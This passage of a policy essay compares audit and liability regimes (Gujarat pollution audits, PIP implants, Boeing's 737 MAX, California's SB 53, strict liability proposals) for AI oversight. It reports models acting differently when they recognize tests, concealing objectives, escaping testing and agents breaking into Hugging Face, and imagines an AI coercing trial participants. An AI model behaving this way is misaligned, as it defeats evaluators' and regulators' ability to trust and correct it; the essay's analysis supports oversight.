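| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Auditors in the ordinary system missed or hid almost two-thirds of the violations. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

The auditors' figures for airborne dust show how they favored their clients. In the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, while back-checks found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings. Auditors who invented readings apparently chose ones that were within the limit but not low enough to look suspicious. Some of this misreporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors'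 readings fell in that range, compared with 14% of the back-check readings.

Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more violations when a factory hadn't chosen them, so the new system didn't work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but air pollution didn't clearly change.

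The size of the drop is uncertain, because a few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary system raised that group's average. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated drop shrank to 0.11. They argue that the extreme readings were real, because those factories had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Honest audits led only the dirtiest factories to cut their pollution, probably because the regulator was most likely to punish them. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its power more than 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when pollution was under one and a half times the limit.

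### Which change did the work?

The experiment does not show how much each change contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of them. The sample was too small to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. For example, if a factory can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable to auditors even with back-checks.

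Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the ordinary system, just when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. This suggests that the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors in the ordinary system also became more accurate after a back-check at a factory they had audited, which is tentative evidence that back-checks work even without a bonus.

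Relying on the bonus alone would be a mistake, though. The best-paid auditors earned only 17,500 rupees ($350) more per audit than the worst-paid, and a factory facing closure could easily offer an auditor more than that to ignore violations.

The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. The regulator was also willing to punish factories, and had cut off water or power to about a tenth of them in the year before the study. Honest reports would probably change little if the regulator never acted on them.

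Gujarat's regulator found the results persuasive enough to adopt random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds studies of development programs. A blogger, gulzar05 (2015), objected that the old system was too weak a comparison, since independent auditors will obviously do better than ones a factory picks and pays. The size of the effect isn't obvious, though, even if its direction may be. The old system also resembles the one Illinois will use for AI developers, who will hire their own auditors under SB 315.

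### When the certifier pays: the PIP breast implants

Another way to make auditors careful is to let victims sue them. In March 2010, inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, was filling many of its implants with an unapproved silicone gel, and the company went into liquidation the same month. PIP could no longer pay its victims, so thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German company that had certified PIP's quality system.

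PIP's purchase records showed that the company bought none of the approved gel in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department that November. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, upheld a finding that TÜV should have noticed the mismatch and made an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

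TÜV Rheinland disagrees. Its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes a sophisticated fraud and notes that French criminal courts recognized TÜV as one of PIP's victims. TÜV's job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the implants.

European law partly supported TÜV. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), a certifier had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine business records, but it did have to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. Each country's law determined whether victims could then sue. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports that courts in Germany, Belgium, Italy and Spain rejected every claim.

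In February 2021, a French appeal court accepted the claims of 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others, mostly because of doubts about which implants they had (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It ordered the certifier, TÜV, to pay each successful plaintiff €3,000 (DW, *PIP breast implants*, 2021), or about €40 million in all. The 2023 ruling overturned the award and sent the question of damages to another court, because the appeal court had held TÜV responsible for implants made from April 2001, before the fraud began. Later French rulings confirmed that TÜV could be liable, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025).

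Liability gives a certifier a reason to look beyond the documents its client prepares. An AI auditor might check a developer's claim of four weeks of testing against its computing records, much as TÜV could have checked gel purchases against the number of implants. But the TÜV case also shows that liability is slow and unpredictable. TÜV missed the clue in 2004, courts were still considering damages in 2023, and the outcome varied by country.

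AI auditors might also lack the money to pay a large court judgment, and a firm that faced ruin over one honest mistake might refuse the work. A cap on damages would make firms less likely to refuse while still leaving them with money at stake. The proposed FRONTIER Act goes much further and would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

### How AI evaluations flatter

The evidence about AI is more scattered than the evidence from Gujarat, because it doesn't include a comparison of a large sample of reported results with independent measurements. But it shows several ways a model can look safer or better than it is.

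Testers may not have enough time or try hard enough to draw out a model's abilities. In its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, METR warned that it had tested the models in a relatively short time, with only simple software to help them act as agents, and that it expected more effort to produce higher scores. A reader who sees only the score would therefore underestimate the models.

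Developers may also publish only their best results. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of models based on users' votes between their answers. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many versions there privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The ranking measures popularity, not safety, but a developer could select safety results in the same way.

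Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. In a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI the same year, models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested. A tester may therefore report a misleadingly good result by honest mistake. It becomes a flattering evaluation if the developer knows that the model recognized the test and reports the result without saying so.

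Outsiders usually struggle to tell whether any of this has happened. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of an evaluation or whether somebody softened or withheld negative findings. Even when outside evaluators get private access, the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Some of the paper's authors work for such evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know these arrangements well but also have an interest in more auditing.

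### Two proposals for AI auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. Level 1, the best of current practice, would be the minimum for frontier AI. Level 2 would be the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors would see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

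Depending on the level, an auditor might need to interview staff and examine a model's internal workings and training, along with the developer's use of computing power and records of safety decisions. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of just checking the company's. They would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

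These levels are a good argument against a broad liability shield, because a developer could pass a level 1 audit while hiding something important. Brundage and colleagues recommend only "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing. These would depend on auditors following best practices and would have to avoid creating a "liability gap".

Anthropic, which would itself have to undergo such evaluations, proposed similar terms in a policy framework in June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Developers would regularly have to engage at least one evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the developer's most capable models and get reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the developer's risk assessment and whether the redactions were appropriate. It couldn't reveal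 confidential information, but would otherwise be largely free to publish its concerns, including any about how the developer had treated it.

The right to publish is an important improvement over a private report to the company. Under the framework, a regulator could also treat insufficient time or access for the evaluator as a violation. Anthropic also says that complying with a federal law of this kind shouldn't by itself give developers immunity, a safe harbor or even a presumption against liability under state law.

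### Which of Gujarat's changes would work for AI?

Central payment seems the easiest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy. Each frontier developer could contribute to a common fund, a possibility suggested in Anthropic's framework. The fund would have to pay for access to models as well as staff time, since METR relied on free access from OpenAI when it investigated the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

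Random assignment is harder for AI audits because few organizations can do them. Gujarat's experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year, but if only three evaluators could test AI models for biological weapons risks, a developer could try to stay on good terms with all of them. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year, which would still prevent a company from dismissing its auditor over a bad report. Anthropic suggests that agencies could randomly assign highly rated evaluators, particularly in high-stakes cases.

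How an agency rates evaluators would then be crucial. Anthropic suggests the rigor of their public reasoning as one possible criterion, but an evaluator can reason well about a weak test. The Gujarat experiment rewarded auditors for accuracy, which someone has to check by repeating their measurements.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation. The FRONTIER Act allows back-checks, but California's planned registry of AI auditors doesn't provide for them. Even with back-checks, paying auditors for accuracy would be difficult, because an auditor that examines two models a year produces too few results to tell carelessness from bad luck. The threat of losing future assignments may work better.

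### What would a back-check measure?

A factory pollutes every day, so a back-checker can measure the harm on a second visit, but a back-checker of AI audits can't wait for a catastrophe to see whether the auditor was right. A regulator can also learn almost nothing from a clean accident record about which test an auditor used. In the worked example, an auditor that examines ten models has an 85% chance of seeing no accident if it uses the weak test, which misses 80% of dangerous models, and a 98% chance if it uses the careful test.

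Repeating the audit is much more informative. Suppose a back-checker uses the careful test, which catches 90% of dangerous models, including all those that the weak test catches. In 14% of models, the back-checker would expose a danger that the weak test missed. Checking all ten models would give a 78% chance of exposing at least one such danger. Checking only two, the same 20% rate as in Gujarat, would reduce that chance to 26%. AI back-checkers should therefore examine nearly every frontier model, which is practical because there are so few of them.

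They could learn still more by comparing scores instead of verdicts. If an auditor reports that a model completed 5% of a set of hacking tasks and a back-checker gets it to complete 40%, the audit was probably poor, even if neither result proves that the model is dangerous. A back-checker could also measure how long it takes to get past a model's safeguards, or check whether the auditor ran all the tests it described.

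But a back-check of an AI audit would need a different method from the original audit. Gujarat's back-checkers could use the same methods as the auditors because the main problem was dishonesty, not faulty equipment. In AI, the test may be at fault, and a model that detects one test may also detect a repeat of it. Back-checkers could instead look for the same behavior in records of the model's ordinary use, which contains fewer signs of a test. But if their results differed from the auditor's, it would be harder to tell whether the auditor had been careless or had made a reasonable choice of method.

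The two teams would also have to examine the same version of the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its system. Developers should keep a copy of each audited version so that they can't blame every disagreement between the teams on an update.

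## Punishing the misleading statement: Boeing's 737 MAX and California's SB 53

A back-check can expose an auditor who misreports what it measured. A law can also punish a developer for misleading its evaluators or the public, regardless of whether anyone is hurt or the model passes an audit. Misleading statements are then a third basis for accountability, alongside harm and compliance. A restaurant that sells horse meat as beef breaks the law even if its kitchen is clean and no customers fall ill.

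### What Boeing's evaluators didn't know

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before American airlines may fly it, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Since 2009, a unit of Boeing employees has done this work at the company. They act for the FAA, but Boeing pays them and they report to Boeing managers. For the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated most of the certification work to this unit, eventually including the safety assessment of the flight controls. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later published, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

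The MAX's engines were larger than those on older 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing originally meant MCAS for unusual high-speed maneuvers, but in 2016 extended it to low speeds, such as those just after takeoff.

The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decided how much extra training pilots of older 737s would need, knew only about the high-speed version of MCAS. Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, noticed the change to MCAS in a simulator that November and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". According to prosecutors, he then failed to correct the record. The group approved a short computer course instead of simulator training. JURIST's *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing*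 (2021) reports that prosecutors also alleged Boeing left essential information about MCAS out of manuals and training materials.

Boeing had a financial reason to want this decision. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training.

A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing a total of 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused the MCAS software to force the plane's nose down. The Lion Air pilots didn't know the software existed, while the Ethiopian pilots knew about it but couldn't regain control (Fortune, 2024).

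The evaluators whom Boeing misled were government employees doing work that the FAA had kept for itself, so delegation doesn't explain all of this. They were independent of Boeing but still relied on it for the facts.

### Would Boeing have paid if nobody had died?

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, specifically the Aircraft Evaluation Group (U.S. Department of Justice, *Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy*, 2021). The department agreed to defer prosecution for three years if Boeing improved its anti-fraud controls and paid more than $2.5 billion. The payment consisted of a $243.6 million fine, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families (Shepardson, Johnson and Rucinski, *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle U.S. criminal probe*).

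About 90% of the money was therefore compensation for harm. Only the fine punished the deception, and the agreement set it equal to what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine of this size deters a company only if the company is certain to get caught. If the government exposed one such deception in four, the fine would have had to exceed $974 million to deter it.

Boeing was charged with deceiving its regulator, but it probably wouldn't have paid anything without the crashes. Conspiracy to defraud doesn't require an injury, so prosecutors could have brought the charge even if every MAX had landed safely. But the Justice Department said the crashes "exposed" the deception (Levin, 2021, *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle 737 Max fraud charge*). The FAA's evaluators learned about the low-speed version of MCAS only after the first crash. Forkner's message was more than two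 years old when Boeing gave it to prosecutors, and they were already investigating by then.

The government also struggled to hold any person responsible. Boeing blamed two low-level employees. The Justice Department accepted that the misconduct wasn't pervasive and didn't require an independent monitor, although Boeing had been slow to cooperate, according to PubKGroup. Prosecutors charged only Forkner. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had kept him uninformed, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022 after less than two hours. Fraud charges against individuals have a serious weakness, because if guilt depends on what the speaker knew, a company is safer when the person who talks to the regulator knows little.

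In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew off another MAX in flight. The Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud program, and Boeing agreed that July to plead guilty. A federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea deal in December because of its terms for choosing a monitor. In May 2025, the department agreed to drop the case. Boeing promised to pay another $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million for the families, and to spend $455 million on safety and compliance. Its two fines totaled twice what it had saved. O'Connor doubted that dismissing the charge served the public interest, but he did so in November 2025, and nobody was convicted.

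Congress had meanwhile dealt with the problem more directly. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the pilots. It also gives the FAA a say in which employees do the work it delegates to manufacturers, and forbids managers from interfering with those employees. The disclosure duty matters most here because a manufacturer can violate it by withholding information.

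### California's ban on misleading statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies both approaches to AI. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year before SB 813. Like the Illinois law modeled on it, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report on their risk assessments when they release a model. The reports must include the results and any involvement of outside evaluators. Developers must also send the state assessments of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

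SB 53 also bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. An exception covers statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances", as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains.

The exception requires both good faith and reasonableness, so a developer whose press office honestly repeats a wrong figure would still have to show that repeating it was reasonable. SB 53 also covers misleading statements, so it could apply to some flattering evaluations that a ban on lying would miss. For example, a low score on hacking tasks after one afternoon's work may be true, but publishing it without the engineers' warning that a week's work would raise it is arguably misleading.

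However, the ban covers only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines much as Illinois does. The ban usually wouldn't cover a misleading claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers.

Legislators weakened SB 53 late in the process. According to the California State Assembly, they added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which applies to each violation and depends on the violation's severity. Several misleading statements could presumably count as separate violations, but it would take hundreds to reach the fine needed to deter a weak test in the worked example.

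Employees could make exposure more likely. Large developers must give them an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about each report. In a retaliation lawsuit, the court can shift the burden of proof to the employer, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, points out that late amendments narrowed the protection, which now mainly covers employees whose job is to manage critical safety risks. Leaving out contractors is a particular mistake, because developers often hire them to test models and they may be best placed to know that a test was cut short.

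### Enforcement so far

California has apparently not yet fined anyone under SB 53. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework seemed to require. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. If ambiguity is a valid defense, developers have another reason to write their frameworks vaguely.

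SB 53's reporting duty also failed its first big test. The law was meant to reveal dangers early by making developers report "critical safety incidents", but another late amendment limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. For example, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the intrusion didn't meet the threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

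*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the basic design of SB 53, which relies on developers to choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which can then inform stricter laws. But the paper also argues that California should strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government hears about serious incidents. Boeing's case supports these recommendations, because a government can't make much use of a penalty for misleading statements if it can't tell which statements are misleading.

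New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and Illinois laws as legislation based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The state's attorney general will be able to sue large developers for false statements or missing reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

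### Older laws with larger penalties

Ordinary consumer protection law may be a greater legal risk to a developer than any of these statutes. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by saying it closely monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies.

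California's unfair-competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court may count a violation each time a misleading claim reaches the public. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on more than 200,000 violations of this law and a related one. That total is close to the $336 million needed in the worked example. The state doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured, although in OpenAI's case it sued only after an attack.

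The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against deceptive claims. In October 2026, it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand was more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). With both internal records and marketing, investigators can prove deception by comparing what a company knew with what it told customers. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

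The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception under its main statute. It has to obtain an order first, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. A developer may therefore face little more than legal fees and embarrassment for its first deceptive safety claim.

### What Anthropic had to tell investors

Anthropic took on much larger risks when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company if the documents for its share offering misstate a material fact or omit one they should have included. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, they must usually prove intent or recklessness.

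Suppose a developer sells 100 million shares while hiding a serious danger, and news of the danger later pushes the share price $5 below the offer price. Investors who could trace their shares to the offering might claim up to $500 million, which is 500 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

Nobody in government vouches for the documents beforehand. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged whether they are accurate. Keeping them accurate therefore depends mostly on the threat of lawsuits.

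Anthropic's IPO filing suggests that this threat encourages some disclosure. The filing disclosed the FTC's investigation and models that had escaped testing (Almazora, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, 2026). It also warned that some models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that the company might become less able to measure how well they were aligned as a result (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Companies are rarely this frank about their own tests. Describing a past problem as only a possibility can also mislead investors. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that others might misuse its users' data when this had allegedly already happened.

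But Anthropic had publicized the dangers of AI for years before it owed anything to shareholders, so it's hard to know how much of this candor came from the law. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the filing plays down the danger to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

Securities law also protects only investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This follows from the legal test, which is whether a fact would matter to a reasonable investor. A model that might shut down a country's payment systems matters to investors partly because the victims could sue. If a legislature fully shielded the developer from those lawsuits, the danger would matter less to investors, and the developer might no longer have to mention it. Securities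 disclosure is therefore a useful addition to liability for harm but a poor substitute for it.

### When saying nothing is cheapest

A developer that finds a danger can admit it, deny it or keep quiet. Suppose that admitting it costs C, that a false denial has a chance e of exposure and a penalty P, and that silence costs S in lost trust or fines for failing to report. The developer tells the truth only if

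C < eP and C < S

In the worked example, admitting the danger would force the developer to pay $0.6 billion for the fix. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is too small to make lying cost more than that, even if exposure is certain. With a $10 billion penalty and a 10% chance of exposure, lying would cost an expected $1 billion, so the developer would do better not to lie. But it would still keep quiet unless silence also cost it more than $0.6 billion.

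Raising the penalty for false statements therefore isn't enough. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that investors can't use the main rule against misleading statements to sue a company over pure silence. They can sue over half-truths, so a company that describes only part of a risk exposes itself to lawsuits that a silent company avoids.

Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* disagreed about this effect. One worried that the ban would discourage developers from talking about catastrophic risk. Another replied that the penalty does more good than harm as long as developers still have to make sufficiently detailed statements. The second view seems right, but it means the ban's value depends on the law's reporting duties. SB 53 requires developers to report the results of their assessments, so they can't stay completely silent.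 The law doesn't specify how thorough those assessments must be, though, and a developer that assesses less has fewer results it could misstate.

One improvement would be to make developers report how long they tested a model, what tools they gave it and whether their own staff expected a longer test to produce a worse result. Leaving out the engineers' warning in the hacking example would then be a clear violation instead of an arguable one.

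Plaintiffs can also use a company's sincere warnings against it. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings at length, including Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly". The groups agree with these warnings and use them as evidence that the companies know they can't control their products.

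That lawsuit may fail, and it seeks a court order, not damages. But a cautious lawyer could read it alongside California's complaint, which challenges OpenAI's reassurances, and advise a developer to publish only what the law requires. One remedy is to protect people who report incidents, as aviation does.

### Amodei's aviation comparison

Amodei no longer thinks disclosure is enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he calls for AI rules modeled on the FAA's. He explains that Anthropic supported transparency laws such as SB 53 when the risks were still unclear, because badly aimed rules could have burdened developers without making anyone safer. He now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules.

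Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. The government could block a model it judged unacceptably risky based on those tests. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add safeguards against political favoritism.

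This would do much more than SB 53 to make developers find dangers and act on them. A developer couldn't avoid a bad result by not testing, and it couldn't release a dangerous model just by describing the danger accurately. A blocked release would also cost far more than $1 million. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, and by common estimates the crisis directly cost Boeing about $20 billion.

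The technology investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dismissed the idea as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans wait for driver's licenses. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. But delay is a real drawback, and a large company like Anthropic can withstand it more easily than a small competitor.

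The 737 MAX suggests a different objection, because the FAA already had the power to withhold approval and Boeing still got the plane certified by evaluators who didn't know how MCAS worked. The power to block a product also gives the developer more reason to hide a bad result. An AI regulator modeled on the FAA as it operated in 2016 could therefore approve models based on misleadingly favorable evaluations.

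Amodei's third-party tests would help if the testers had their own access to the model and didn't rely on the developer's description of it. The testers could then compare the developer's claims with their own results, which would also make a ban on misleading statements more effective. If this raised the chance of exposing a false denial from 5% to 50%, the penalty needed to deter it in the worked example would fall from $12 billion to $1.2 billion.

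## Strict liability proposals for frontier AI

Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm its model causes, even if an outside tester missed the danger or the developer honestly described tests that did not make the model safer. Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers today, but some scholars, advocates and members of Congress want strict liability to apply too. The European Union has already adopted a form of strict liability that covers software.

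### Why Weil thinks negligence isn't enough

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes a detailed case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that AI companies put strangers at risk and that their prices don't reflect this risk. Liability could correct this even if the government doesn't know how to make a model safe, because companies that expect to pay for the harm have a reason to find out how.

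Weil describes two gaps in current law in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024). First, a victim must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and in Weil's reading, not building or releasing the model doesn't count. A developer could therefore follow the best known practices, release a model that nobody knows how to control, and owe nothing when it hurts someone. Second, most of the expected harm comes from catastrophes so large that victims could never collect their damages.

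Weil would close the first gap by treating some AI work as an "abnormally dangerous activity". In *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It*, he compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil considers training frontier models clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power. It is harder to establish whether the training is dangerous enough, and a judge would have to decide that.

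Ramakrishnan replies that negligence can already cover the decision to release a model. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also doubts that courts would call AI development abnormally dangerous, since they usually apply that doctrine to people who use dangerous things rather than to sellers, such as gun dealers. Dangerous AI may also become too common to count as abnormally dangerous. Anthropic's Jack Clark predicted in April 2026 that open Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of his company's newest models within a year and a half.

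Ramakrishnan is probably right that a jury could find a release negligent. But the victim would have to show that the model's risks outweighed its benefits, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Strict liability would avoid this dispute, and a legislature could impose it without waiting for judges to extend an old doctrine.

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview by Daniel Filan, Weil says that some mandatory precautions may be worthwhile, as long as the law states that they don't displace the right to sue. Under such a law, a developer that passed an audit could still be sued.

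### Damages for catastrophes that haven't happened

Weil would close the second gap with punitive damages. If a model injured people who could sue, and the same failing might have led to a catastrophe, the court would also charge the developer for part of that larger risk. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. If some of them fell ill and sued, their punitive damages would reflect the chance that a system that behaves this way could have done something far worse.

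The punitive damages for one victim would be

S = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes that nobody could pay for. Cₚ is the victim's ordinary compensation, and Cₜ is the total compensation that the developer should expect to owe everyone the model injures. Eₚ measures how closely the victim's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve this kind of injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. Eₐ is the average of Eₚ across all injuries.

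Suppose that a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so N is $1 billion. It also causes $100 million of ordinary harm. Half of this comes from deceiving people, which is closely connected to the catastrophic risk (0.9), and half from factual mistakes, which are not (0.1). The average is 0.5. A victim who lost $2 million to the model's deception would receive

$1 billion × 2% × (0.9 / 0.5) = $36 million

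in punitive damages. One who lost $2 million to a mistake would receive $4 million. With 25 victims of each kind, the punitive damages would add up to $1 billion, exactly the expected harm from the catastrophe.

The formula makes it hard for a developer to save money by fixing only the visible symptoms. If a developer stopped the deception without reducing the catastrophic risk, the 25 victims of mistakes would share the whole $1 billion, or $40 million each. A developer could avoid the punitive damages without reducing that risk only by preventing every ordinary injury.

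This is a serious weakness if a catastrophe is likely to come without warning. Suppose that a model poses a catastrophic risk worth $1 billion, and that the only plausible warning is an accident that has a 1% chance of happening and would do $100 million of harm. Cₜ is then $1 million, and after the accident the developer would owe the victims $100 billion in punitive damages, which many developers couldn't pay. But Weil suggests that juries could instead estimate Cₜ from the harm the model did before the company withdrew it. That would make Cₜ $100 million and the punitive damages $1 billion. Since the accident has only a 1% chance of happening, the developer would expect to pay just $10 million for the $1 billion risk. Weil acknowledges that his framework wouldn't work very well if companies expect warnings to be rare.

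The proposal also depends on someone estimating N. Weil suggests using evaluations to estimate the probability that a model is capable of causing each kind of catastrophe, and the probability that it would do so if it were capable. A jury would ask what a reasonable person would have concluded from the information the developer had, or should have had, at the time, so in theory a developer couldn't reduce its damages just by not testing. But if the developer had recorded the chance of catastrophe as 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, and the jury believed it, its punitive damages would fall by 99%. This gives developers a new reason to produce evaluations that understate the risk, unless independent experts can show that the estimate was too low.

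Existing law is also an obstacle. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and Weil finds no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. A legislature could remove the malice or recklessness requirement, but it could not change the constitutional limits on the size of punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. The deception victim in the example would receive a punitive award of 18 times their compensation.

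### The Future of Life Institute's two model bills

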